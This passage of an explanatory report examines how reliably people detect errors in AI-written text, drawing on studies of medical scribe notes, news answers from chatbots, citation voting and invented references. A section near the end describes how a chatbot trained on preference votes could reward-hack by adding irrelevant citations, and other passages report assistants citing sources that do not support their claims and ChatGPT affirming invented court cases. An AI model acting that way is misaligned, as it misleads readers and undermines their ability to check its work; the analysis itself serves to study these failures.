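All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes, such as failing to recognise ketoacidosis in a patient's message, they would have made on their own. The sample is also small. Five catches out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 10% to 50%, and other errors might be easier or harder to spot than these four. Serious errors probably appear in a smaller share of drafts in practice than the 22% in this experiment. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text, doctors would catch an even smaller share of them.

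### Detection rates for different errors

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* brings together results from several studies of human reviewers:

| Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | Factual errors and omissions in AI replies | About a quarter to a third |
| Clinicians with the source beside the text | Omissions | 50% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words | 62% on average |

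The radiologists had the easiest task, because the rest of a sentence often shows that a word is missing. Even so, the best radiologist caught 92% of the errors and the worst caught 42%. That gap is larger than the differences between the studies, so the choice of reviewer may matter as much as the instructions.

In another test, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained an incorrect statement, and they were right 81% and 69% of the time. Those figures include the correct texts that the physicians rightly passed, so they aren't error detection rates.

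In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is surprising, because an omission leaves no wrong statement in the draft for a doctor to notice. But the simulation had only four faulty drafts, so there were very few examples of each kind to compare.

Real AI notes contain both kinds of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the note. Repeated searches of the 565 notes turned up 13,678 possible errors. Two AI models then tried to refute the 5,898 that passed a filter for importance, and 618 remained. About 31% of the notes had at least one of these. The largest group was missing or wrong allergy and medication information. Two of the three products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.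 These descriptions look normal, so a doctor will notice the mistake only by remembering that the visit took place by phone.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. When ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's warnings were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a comparison across five countries, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the software may have flagged harmless wording.

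### Reviewed AI drafts against human work alone

Human review may be worthwhile even if it misses many errors, as long as the final text is better than what people would have written themselves. The studies that compare reviewed AI text with text people wrote themselves are small, and none counts every error in both.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) studied 47 first-year medical students at Yale. Each student examined an actor playing a patient, wrote a note, and then revised it using an AI note made from a recording of the same visit. Raters who did not know which notes were revised scored both versions on ten elements, from 0 to 100.

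The average score for the chief complaint, the opening statement of why the patient came, fell from 69 to 60, while the other nine scores barely changed. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes included it in that section. Some students probably adopted the AI's shorter wording and lost a fact they had originally included. The evidence for the drop is borderline (p = 0.05). Even if the AI notes had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such result.

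Of the 12 students with the lowest original scores, 9 improved, while two thirds of those in the top quarter got worse. Much of this could happen even if the AI neither helped weaker writers nor harmed stronger ones, because unusually low or high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

On average, students with AI did no better than students without it, and they had to do a second round of writing. This may be because they started with good notes of their own, whereas a doctor who uses an AI scribe usually starts with the AI's draft.

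*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* studied physicians who did start with AI drafts. The researchers audited 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. This detection rate is much higher than in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but it is based on a single error that should have been easy to check.

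The same physicians also wrote notes without AI. In the six cases where the AI draft had omitted something, 21 of their 36 handwritten notes (58%) omitted it too. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details were unimportant, though it also shows that human notes are incomplete. Because the comparison includes only cases where the AI left something out, it can't show whether physicians or the AI omit more overall.

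A pilot at NYU Langone Health suggests the opposite. AI drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays, and residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI text than of physician-written text. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. If the senior doctors were reviewing the edited versions, the residents' review did not reduce errors to the level in physician-written notes, and the senior doctors found errors the residents had missed.

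Reviewing AI drafts can also take up the time they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real use, doctors seldom chose the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The drafts also tended to be longer than the replies clinicians write, so there was more to read.

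### Failing to look

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot of AI notes at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors signed nearly 15% of the notes without editing them. The doctors may have read these notes and found nothing to fix, since 94.7% of notes in the pilot were free of serious errors. To find out whether people check AI text, researchers have to record what they open and read.

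Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did this with 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and a button for searching the web. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened:

| Questions checked on a website other than an AI tool | Participants |
|---|---|
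| None | 63 |
| One to five | 54 |
| All six | 82 |

Nearly three quarters of the participants either always checked or never checked. Some of the 63 questioned the chatbot further or asked another AI tool, and only 13% of participants did nothing beyond reading the answers.

Readers visited websites about equally often for right and wrong answers, which is the most worrying result for anyone relying on them to check. They checked a little more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that belief was an unreliable guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

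People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other websites. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 93% lower odds of checking. But participants rated their trust after the task, so checking may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to check.

The chatbot always linked to its sources, but participants mostly ignored the links, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. People who wanted to check an answer preferred to run their own search. Searching separately gives some protection against linked pages that merely agree with a wrong answer, but it also means that requiring citations did little to direct people's checking.

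Participants who opened more websites weren't more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so someone who searched would often find the same mistake. In the formula above, $l$ was high for these people but $n$ was not. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, though they chose to do so and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

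Half of the participants saw answers with emojis and an enthusiastic tone, which about doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). This style had no significant effect on how often they checked or how accurate they were.

These checking rates are probably higher than those in ordinary life, because participants knew that software was recording their browsing, had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

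A warning is the easiest way to prompt people to check AI text, but the evidence that warnings work is weak. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods they read.

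Even a warning that reduces overreliance may not improve judgement. In an experiment listed in the same review, Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The tasks were questions from a law school admission test and numerical estimates. The interventions reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. For example, if a disclaimer lowers people's acceptance of right answers from 80% to 60% and of wrong answers from 60% to 40%, they accept fewer errors but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap is still 20 points.

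Compulsory checks deal with this failure more directly. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had to rate every cited passage before continuing, so all of them looked. When the AI was wrong, they still gave up a third of their own correct answers, a failure that occurred after they had looked at the passages.

### Failing to notice

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tried to identify careless reviewers from their mouse and keyboard activity. They gave 77 people 15 minutes for each task with a chatbot whose responses contained planted errors. In one task, participants summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot's version had 11 errors. For example, it replaced "particulates" with "cells" in a statement about what sneezing flushes out. Participants also planned a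 trip to Copenhagen using chatbot information with 20 planted errors, such as wrong admission prices, and ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the Moon or in a desert.

The researchers scored overreliance on the article and the trip by the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. They then looked for patterns of activity that went with high or low scores:

| Task | More overreliance | Less overreliance |
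|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy or paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes followed by edits |
| Article | Rapid scrolling, then copying or pasting long passages | Reading the task first, then changing particular words |
| Survival items | Returning to the chatbot's list for each item | Reading the chatbot's answer once, then ranking alone |

Part of this is close to true by definition. A participant who pastes the chatbot's whole summary keeps all 11 errors, while one who uses two of its sentences may keep only one or two, even if neither notices anything wrong. Heavy copying would therefore go with a high score whether or not it reflects careless reading. The patterns could still serve as a warning sign in a product, since text pasted unchanged keeps all its errors.

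Time pressure may also have affected the results. Liu and colleagues set a deadline short enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish, and some may have copied text because they had no time to read it. The researchers proposed software that highlights names and numbers as a user pastes them, or splits long passages into smaller parts for review, but did not test either idea.

To help people notice errors, a tool has to show them where to look. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning when an AI system tended to fail helped people check its output better and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. They also report that highlighting the words for which an AI model's confidence is lowest can change what people do. But highlighting depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its errors. In Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, highlighting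 lowered trust even when it indicated high confidence.

Highlighting can't mark a fact that is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether AI reviewers, rather than people, could catch such omissions. The researchers removed one fact from each of nearly 300 clinical notes and asked AI judges to score the incomplete and complete versions against the transcript. With ordinary instructions, even the best judge scored the complete note higher only 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. When facts were added or altered instead, the judges scored the original note higher 79% to 94% of the time.

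The AI reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With this method, a system flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. It flagged none in a subset of 33 cases where the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

On real notes from commercial scribes, the same system flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission. When it flagged one of these notes, it named the missing fact about three quarters of the time. It also flagged 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no errors, though some of those flags may have been right.

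A person could use the same method, since it is easier to check whether a note mentions a penicillin allergy than whether anything is missing. However, the study did not test the method on human reviewers, and a person or software would have to produce a complete list for every document.

### Forced reflection and failing to correct

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI draft, using measures that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested three of these measures on 34 employees of a large company, who wrote answers to eight questions about subjects such as leave and health insurance. For each question, participants had an AI draft and a reference document of about 555 words. Four of the drafts were wrong.

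Each participant worked with one forcing function on half of the questions:

- writing an answer before seeing the AI draft
- reading the document before seeing the question and the draft
- seeing highlights on the sentences in the document that most resembled the draft

Participants used some of the AI's text in 92% of cases where the draft was right and 13% of cases where it was wrong. They were far better at rejecting faulty drafts than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but their conditions were also more favourable. They had instructions to check the draft against a short document beside it, and half of the drafts were wrong. To catch outdated vaccination advice in a reply to a patient, a doctor has to know the current advice or look it up.

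None of the forcing functions significantly reduced the use of wrong drafts. This is weak evidence that they don't work, because only about 11 people tried each one and there was little overreliance to reduce (participants had used a wrong draft in about 18 of 136 cases). The highlighting also worked badly, and participants complained that it rarely marked the sentence with the answer. Ashktorab and colleagues describe earlier research on decisions, where forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best.

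Making people write first on some questions may increase their use of AI text on others. On questions where they didn't have to write first, people in the write-first group used AI text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people saved effort whenever they could, but the groups were small and the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09).

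People sometimes see the right answer and still fail to remove the wrong one. In one task, the AI draft said that an employee could use a company credit card to book a hotel for personal travel. One participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule, which is to use a personal card, so the finished answer contradicted itself. Simply counting drafts as accepted or rejected doesn't capture this case, because the participant did both.

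People can also reject a wrong draft without writing a good replacement. Raters scored every final answer on six criteria. Answers met an average of 5.77 criteria when the draft was right and 4.34 when it was wrong. Suppose that every answer that used a wrong draft had scored zero and all the others had scored 5.77. The average would still have been about

$$0.867 \times 5.77 \approx 5.0$$

Overreliance can therefore account for only about half of the drop. The rest must come from answers that used none of the faulty text. Some of those writers had to compose an answer from the document, and their answers were worse than the AI's correct drafts. The questions may also have been harder, since everyone got wrong drafts for the same four questions. One was about the length of maternity leave, which the document didn't give, so the best answer was to say that.

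The paper also sorts users into types and reports that "appropriate reliers" wrote the best answers. These groups are hard to interpret because the paper counts 19 people as ignoring correct drafts, but if participants used 92% of the 136 correct drafts, only about 11 went unused.

Liu and colleagues also found that people can notice a problem, ask about it, and still not correct it. Nine participants paused during the survival task to question the chatbot about its answer, with one asking, "But there is no air on the moon?" They tended to accept the wrong ranking eventually, and one wrote that the chatbot had convinced them. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so one that admits mistakes when challenged might do less harm. But more reminders to be careful would probably not have helped these participants, because they were already suspicious and needed evidence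 from a source other than the chatbot.

The most promising remedy for this kind of failure is to give reviewers the correct information while they edit, such as the source passage that contradicts the claim. An editing tool could also prompt them to delete or replace a doubtful sentence, which would keep them from adding text that contradicts it. If a reviewer doesn't know enough to settle the question, the draft has to go to someone else.

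### Checking only a sample

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to check all, some or none of an AI system's output, so they don't directly test periodic checks. The study closest to such a test is *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which appears to describe the same pilot as the commentary on notes at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, made-up content and bias, and rated how much harm each error could cause.

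If 94.7% of the evaluated notes had no serious errors, 19 had at least one. At that rate, about 400 of all the notes would have had a serious error, so correcting the 19 would have fixed fewer than one in twenty of the faulty notes. If the physicians caught only a third of the faulty notes they evaluated, as the doctors did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, about 16% of notes would actually have had serious errors.

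The pilot had no comparison group, and the evaluation was in addition to a doctor's usual sign-off. The pilot therefore doesn't show what would happen if an organisation checked a sample of notes instead of reviewing every one.

Evidence on how a periodic check affects later trust is even more indirect. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether the chatbot's first answer was right didn't significantly affect how often people agreed with it overall. Participants also didn't check websites less as the session went on. But nobody told them whether the first answer was right, so seeing it was not much like getting the result of a check. The session also had only six questions, which may be too few for people to become complacent.

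A periodic check could make people more careful if it regularly turned up errors they had missed. It could also falsely reassure them. For example, if 5% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer notices a third of the errors, the reviewer has a 71% chance of finding no errors in 20 drafts.

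## Audits, usage logs and surveys of systems in use

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The BBC led the project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. According to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had a significant problem with their sources.

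### How journalists scored the answers

The broadcasters used 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They chose topics that most of them had covered, and didn't select questions to provoke errors. Each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, usually in its own language. Finland's Yle used both Finnish and Swedish, bringing the total to 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. Journalists scored 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant wrote each one.

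They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. A factual error was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Significant sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no sources at all. The report's counts give these shares of answers with a significant issue:

| | Any issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
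|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| **All** | **45%** | **31%** | **17%** | **14%** |

The accuracy column leaves out misquotations. Including them raises the overall figure to 20% and puts all four assistants between 18% and 22%.

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the lowest rate of significant factual errors, so an assistant's citations can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Gemini also accounts for much of the overall result. Among the other assistants' answers, about 34% had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing problem.

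Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify. One answer about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

The prompts may have encouraged this. Each one began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have followed it only in its wording. If so, the request made the answers sound better sourced without giving readers anything to check. But the broadcasters didn't also ask the questions without the request, so its effect is unknown.

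### Errors that a link would and would not expose

In 288 of the 464 answers with a significant factual error (62%), the assistant cited the broadcaster's own article but misreported it. For example, ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way, so a reader who opened the article could have caught the mistake.

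Copilot claimed that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article that had reported such a trial in 2006. Opening the source would have helped less in this case, because a reader would have to notice the date to see the problem. The outdated claim would still score full marks for citation recall and precision.

Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. In May 2025, for instance, ChatGPT wrongly identified Francis as the current pope, and one of its sources was the Wikipedia page about Yle. In an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak.

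Some assistants also cited pages that did not exist. All four could search the web, but they evidently did not limit their citations to pages they had fetched.

### How far to trust the 45% figure

The 45% may be too low. The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant issue that a journalist had flagged, which removes false alarms but would not find errors in answers that a journalist had passed.

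The figure may also be too high. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their articles. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them, but it doesn't stop a journalist from being strict with all four.

The 45% figure also depends on how many criteria the journalists used. An answer counts toward it if it fails any one of them, so adding a criterion could raise the total but not lower it. The 20% figure is more relevant for readers who want to know how often an answer contains a serious factual error or misquotation.

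### Changes since the first BBC study

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in that test to 37% of 237 in the later one. The margin of error on this 14-point drop is roughly 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Two changes between the rounds could have affected the result in opposite directions. The broadcasters had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants. But the second round used free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the first used paid ones.

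The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The number of answers to the BBC without a link to a specific page fell from 25 in the first round to one in the second. But Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 47% of its answers to the BBC, about the same as before, so adding links did not ensure that they supported the claims.

These results describe products from mid-2025. By the time the report came out in October, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. DW's announcement of *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. They seem not to have published a follow-up by July 2026. The EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures that month, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect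 public service media* (2026).

### Audits from 2026

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a series of audits that repeat the same questions over time. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation on sensitive topics such as asylum support. But some answers gave outdated facts as current, and some presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

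Periodic checks can miss errors when a chatbot's answers change from day to day. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days. A reviewer who checks it once has an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though a fifth of the people who ask will get a wrong answer. Checking on five separate days would reveal at least one error about two thirds of the time, if each day's answer is independent.

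Results for chatbots may not apply to the AI summaries above search results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested both with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, but the AI summaries did worse. The broadcasters had considered testing Google's AI Overviews in 2025 but left them out because Google often didn't provide one for questions about current news.

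In a 2026 audit, Fox and colleagues found errors in 31% of AI-drafted medical notes. This figure is not comparable with the broadcasters' 45%, because Fox and colleagues used AI models to find the errors, while the broadcasters relied on one set of human ratings and also counted problems with sourcing and tone.

### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time but not always, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

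The 94.7% includes people who check very rarely. Someone with a 5% chance of checking each answer has a 95% chance of checking at least one of 60. Even if everyone responds truthfully, the survey result could therefore be almost the same whether people check one answer in twenty or most of them.

The survey also counted many activities as verification, including discussing the topic with a friend and asking the chatbot how confident it was. The most common were searching for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said. On average, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that they check answers only when something seems obviously false. People who check only then will miss most of the errors in a fluent summary, because those errors seldom look obvious.

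About 81% of survey respondents said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The other 19% may have had only correct answers or may not have noticed mistakes. The survey can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show how well people's checks work.

Other surveys suggest less caution. According to the EBU and BBC, just over a third of UK adults say they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately, and almost half of those under 35 do. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is much lower than 95%, but both figures can be true because people can check an answer by running their own search, without clicking its links.

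### What people do with references

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in nine chat systems. The students had to judge the accuracy of each answer, but the researchers didn't mention the references or ask anyone to open them. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates of the nine systems, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with less accurate references.

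The main text of the paper doesn't say whether the rates are shares of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer on average, which would be a reasonable amount of checking. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of the answers, they accepted most answers without opening any references.

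The study is also weak evidence of how the public behaves because it had only 12 participants, all students. Doing assigned tasks with no consequences might have lowered the rates, but judging accuracy for researchers who were recording their clicks might have raised them. In the larger experiments described earlier, participants also checked sources infrequently, opening at least one link in about a quarter of cases in one and hovering over a citation for about a tenth of answers in another.

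The survey and the click rates measure different things, so they don't show that people lie about checking. Both would be accurate if most people check now and then, often without using the links provided. To directly compare what people say with what they do, researchers would have to ask people how often they check and then record how often the same people do.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

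Records of real conversations avoid the artificial tasks, though they show only what people type. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 98,007 conversations from two public collections, one of chats that users had chosen to share and one of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to the recording. They paired each answer with the user's next message and had an AI model classify the message:

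- **checking**, such as asking for a source or "Are you sure?"
- **challenging**, such as saying the answer is wrong or proposing a correction
- **accepting**, which means carrying on without doing either

Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it. This figure doesn't measure how many answers people verified. It includes replies such as "Are you sure?", which ask the same system that made the claim and may only get the mistake again. The records don't include clicks, so someone who opens a source, finds that it supports the answer and moves on is counted as accepting it. The analysis also leaves out answers that got no reply, so it misses people who checked an answer elsewhere and left.

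The classification adds some uncertainty. One person reviewed 400 of the model's labels, agreeing with 89% of the 200 for checking and 92% of the 200 for challenging. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a scrutiny rate of about 71% or more. These sceptical conversations were most common when people wanted technical help, perhaps because faulty code or instructions often fail as soon as someone tries them, while an error in a summary has no such immediate effect.

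Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one than if they had accepted it. Most of this gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from a 2.9-point decrease to a 7.6-point increase, depending on the method and conversation length. So questioning one answer probably does little to make users question the next. This is only indirect evidence about periodic checks, since most of these users never learned whether the answer they had questioned was right.

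Users also questioned answers more often when the answer contained a web address. Relative to accepting an answer, checking it was 1.73 times as common and challenging it 1.86 times as common when it contained a web address as when it did not, after adjustment for the platform, the topic and other differences. One might expect the opposite if links mainly reassured people. But the links may not have caused the extra scrutiny, because sceptical users are more likely both to ask for links and to question the answers.

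Phrases that claim support, such as "research shows" or "experts say", appeared in 31.9% of the answers and web addresses in only 1.33%, a ratio of 24 to one. Biswas and Lin estimate that their software wrongly detected some of these phrases and that the true ratio is between 10 and 20 to one. Users probably also saw sources more often than the ratio suggests. Perplexity is a search product that lists its sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contained a web address, so the collections must have lost many of the links that appeared on screen.

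### Votes for answers with more citations

Citations can also affect which answers people prefer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. Between March and May 2025, the site collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

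The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner from the differences between two answers:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(\Delta s + \sum_k \beta_k \Delta x_k\right)\right)}$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the difference in general strength between the two AI models. Each $\Delta x_k$ is the difference between their answers in one feature, such as length or number of citations, on a normalised scale. A positive coefficient $\beta_k$ means answers with more of that feature tend to win. The coefficient was 0.21 for citations and 0.33 for length.

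For about 800 conversations, an AI system also read the cited pages and judged whether each one supported its claim. The coefficient for votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit advantage in either kind would win about 57% of the votes. Contradictory citations had no significant effect.

This fits the finding in some experiments that even irrelevant citations can raise trust, but the analysis is correlational, so it doesn't establish that irrelevant citations led people to vote for an answer. Voters may have preferred thorough answers, which make more claims and so tend to have more citations of both kinds. The AI system's labelling mistakes could also make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. If it labelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, for example because it couldn't read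 a page properly, the "irrelevant" group would include citations that voters had good reason to favor.

Voters also rewarded qualities other than citations. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning but generally won more often. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, perhaps because its articles are long and sometimes out of date.

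### What these votes would reward in training

Developers often train a reward model to predict human votes, then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose they did this with the Search Arena votes and the reward model learned the coefficients above. Ignoring everything else about the answer, its score would be

$$\text{reward} = 0.29\,S + 0.27\,I$$

where $S$ measures the supporting citations and $I$ the irrelevant ones. An irrelevant citation would earn 93% as much as a supporting one. It may take several searches to find a page that supports a claim, whereas almost any page can serve as an irrelevant citation. The easiest way for the chatbot to raise its score would be to add links without checking them.

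This would be a form of reward hacking. The reward model learns whatever predicts votes, so the training would work even if the votes reflected length or thoroughness instead of the citations. It would also produce answers that are harder to check, because readers would have to look through more links to find a useful one.

Developers could subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ for irrelevant citations:

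$$\text{reward} = 0.29\,S + (0.27 - \lambda)\,I$$

If the penalty $\lambda$ is greater than 0.27, adding an irrelevant citation lowers the score. Applying the penalty requires an automated judge of whether each source supports its claim, and different judges can give widely different results. Miroyan and colleagues propose combining predicted preferences with measures of factual accuracy and of whether citations match their claims. They did not train a chatbot on the votes, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

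### Invented references in published papers

Invented references still get into research papers, even though researchers put their names to their work and journals usually have other researchers review it before publication. A 2026 audit of 111 million references in research papers estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones.

That would be about one reference in 755 if all 111 million came from 2025. The audit also covered earlier years, so the share for 2025 must be higher. Any such estimate depends on telling invented references from real ones with garbled details, which is difficult to automate, as the tests of citing from memory showed.

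A survey in *GhostCite* (2026), another study of invalid references in research papers, suggests why such references go undetected. Of the 94 researchers surveyed, 41.5% said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among those who reviewed papers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% said they never suspected fake ones.

The survey is small, but its respondents admit to not checking, which is in one way more convincing than surveys in which people say they check. Researchers have little reason to admit to carelessness they don't practise, so the true rates may well be higher. Still, the risk from an unchecked entry depends on its source. An entry copied from a publisher's website will nearly always describe a real paper, while one from a chatbot may not.

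The answers also suggest that authors and reviewers may each be relying on the other to check references. If authors catch 60% of invented references and reviewers independently catch 60% of the rest, 16% reach publication. If reviewers assume the authors have checked and catch only 5% of the rest, 38% reach publication.

### A court filing with invented cases

In the best-known legal example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline in New York over an injury filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Biswas and Lin note that a federal court sanctioned the lawyers.

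The lawyer who did the research for the brief had asked ChatGPT, the same system that had made the error, whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. A colleague then signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited. The airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they looked for the cases and couldn't find them.

Sign-off failed here, but the people who looked up the case noticed that it didn't exist. An invented case is easier to catch this way than a real case that doesn't support the argument, because a search of a legal database won't find the invented one.

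### Why known failures don't show how often checks succeed

The audit estimates only how many invented references were left after checking. The same 146,932 published references could come from very different situations:

| Share removed by checks | Invented references in drafts | Removed before publication |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 163,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 294,000 | 147,000 |
| 90% | 1,469,000 | 1,322,000 |

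The published total is the same in the first and last rows, even though authors and reviewers catch one in ten invented references in the first row and nine in ten in the last. People outside a project usually don't hear about the fake references an author deletes from a draft.

A rise in published fake citations could mean that people are checking less, but it would also happen if more people used AI to write papers and checked as carefully as before. If checks removed 90% of fake citations, doubling the number in drafts would double the number in print.

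Court cases are an even more selective sample. They become public only if the lawyers who filed the brief miss an invented citation and someone else catches it. Because every such case involves a failed check, these cases can't be used to estimate how often lawyers catch invented citations. An increase in reported cases could mean that judges and opposing lawyers have started to look harder. The known cases also understate the number of failures, because they leave out fakes that nobody noticed.

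To estimate how often checks succeed, an organisation has to know what was in the drafts. It can keep the AI's original text and have someone examine it thoroughly, or plant known errors. It can also have two people check the same drafts without seeing each other's results. If the first finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of those are the same, the total number of errors is roughly

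$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 invented references, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40, so the first reviewer caught about 75% and the second about 60%. Together they found 36, which leaves about 4 that both missed. The formula assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If some fakes are so convincing that both reviewers tend to miss them, the true total is higher and each reviewer caught a smaller share than estimated.
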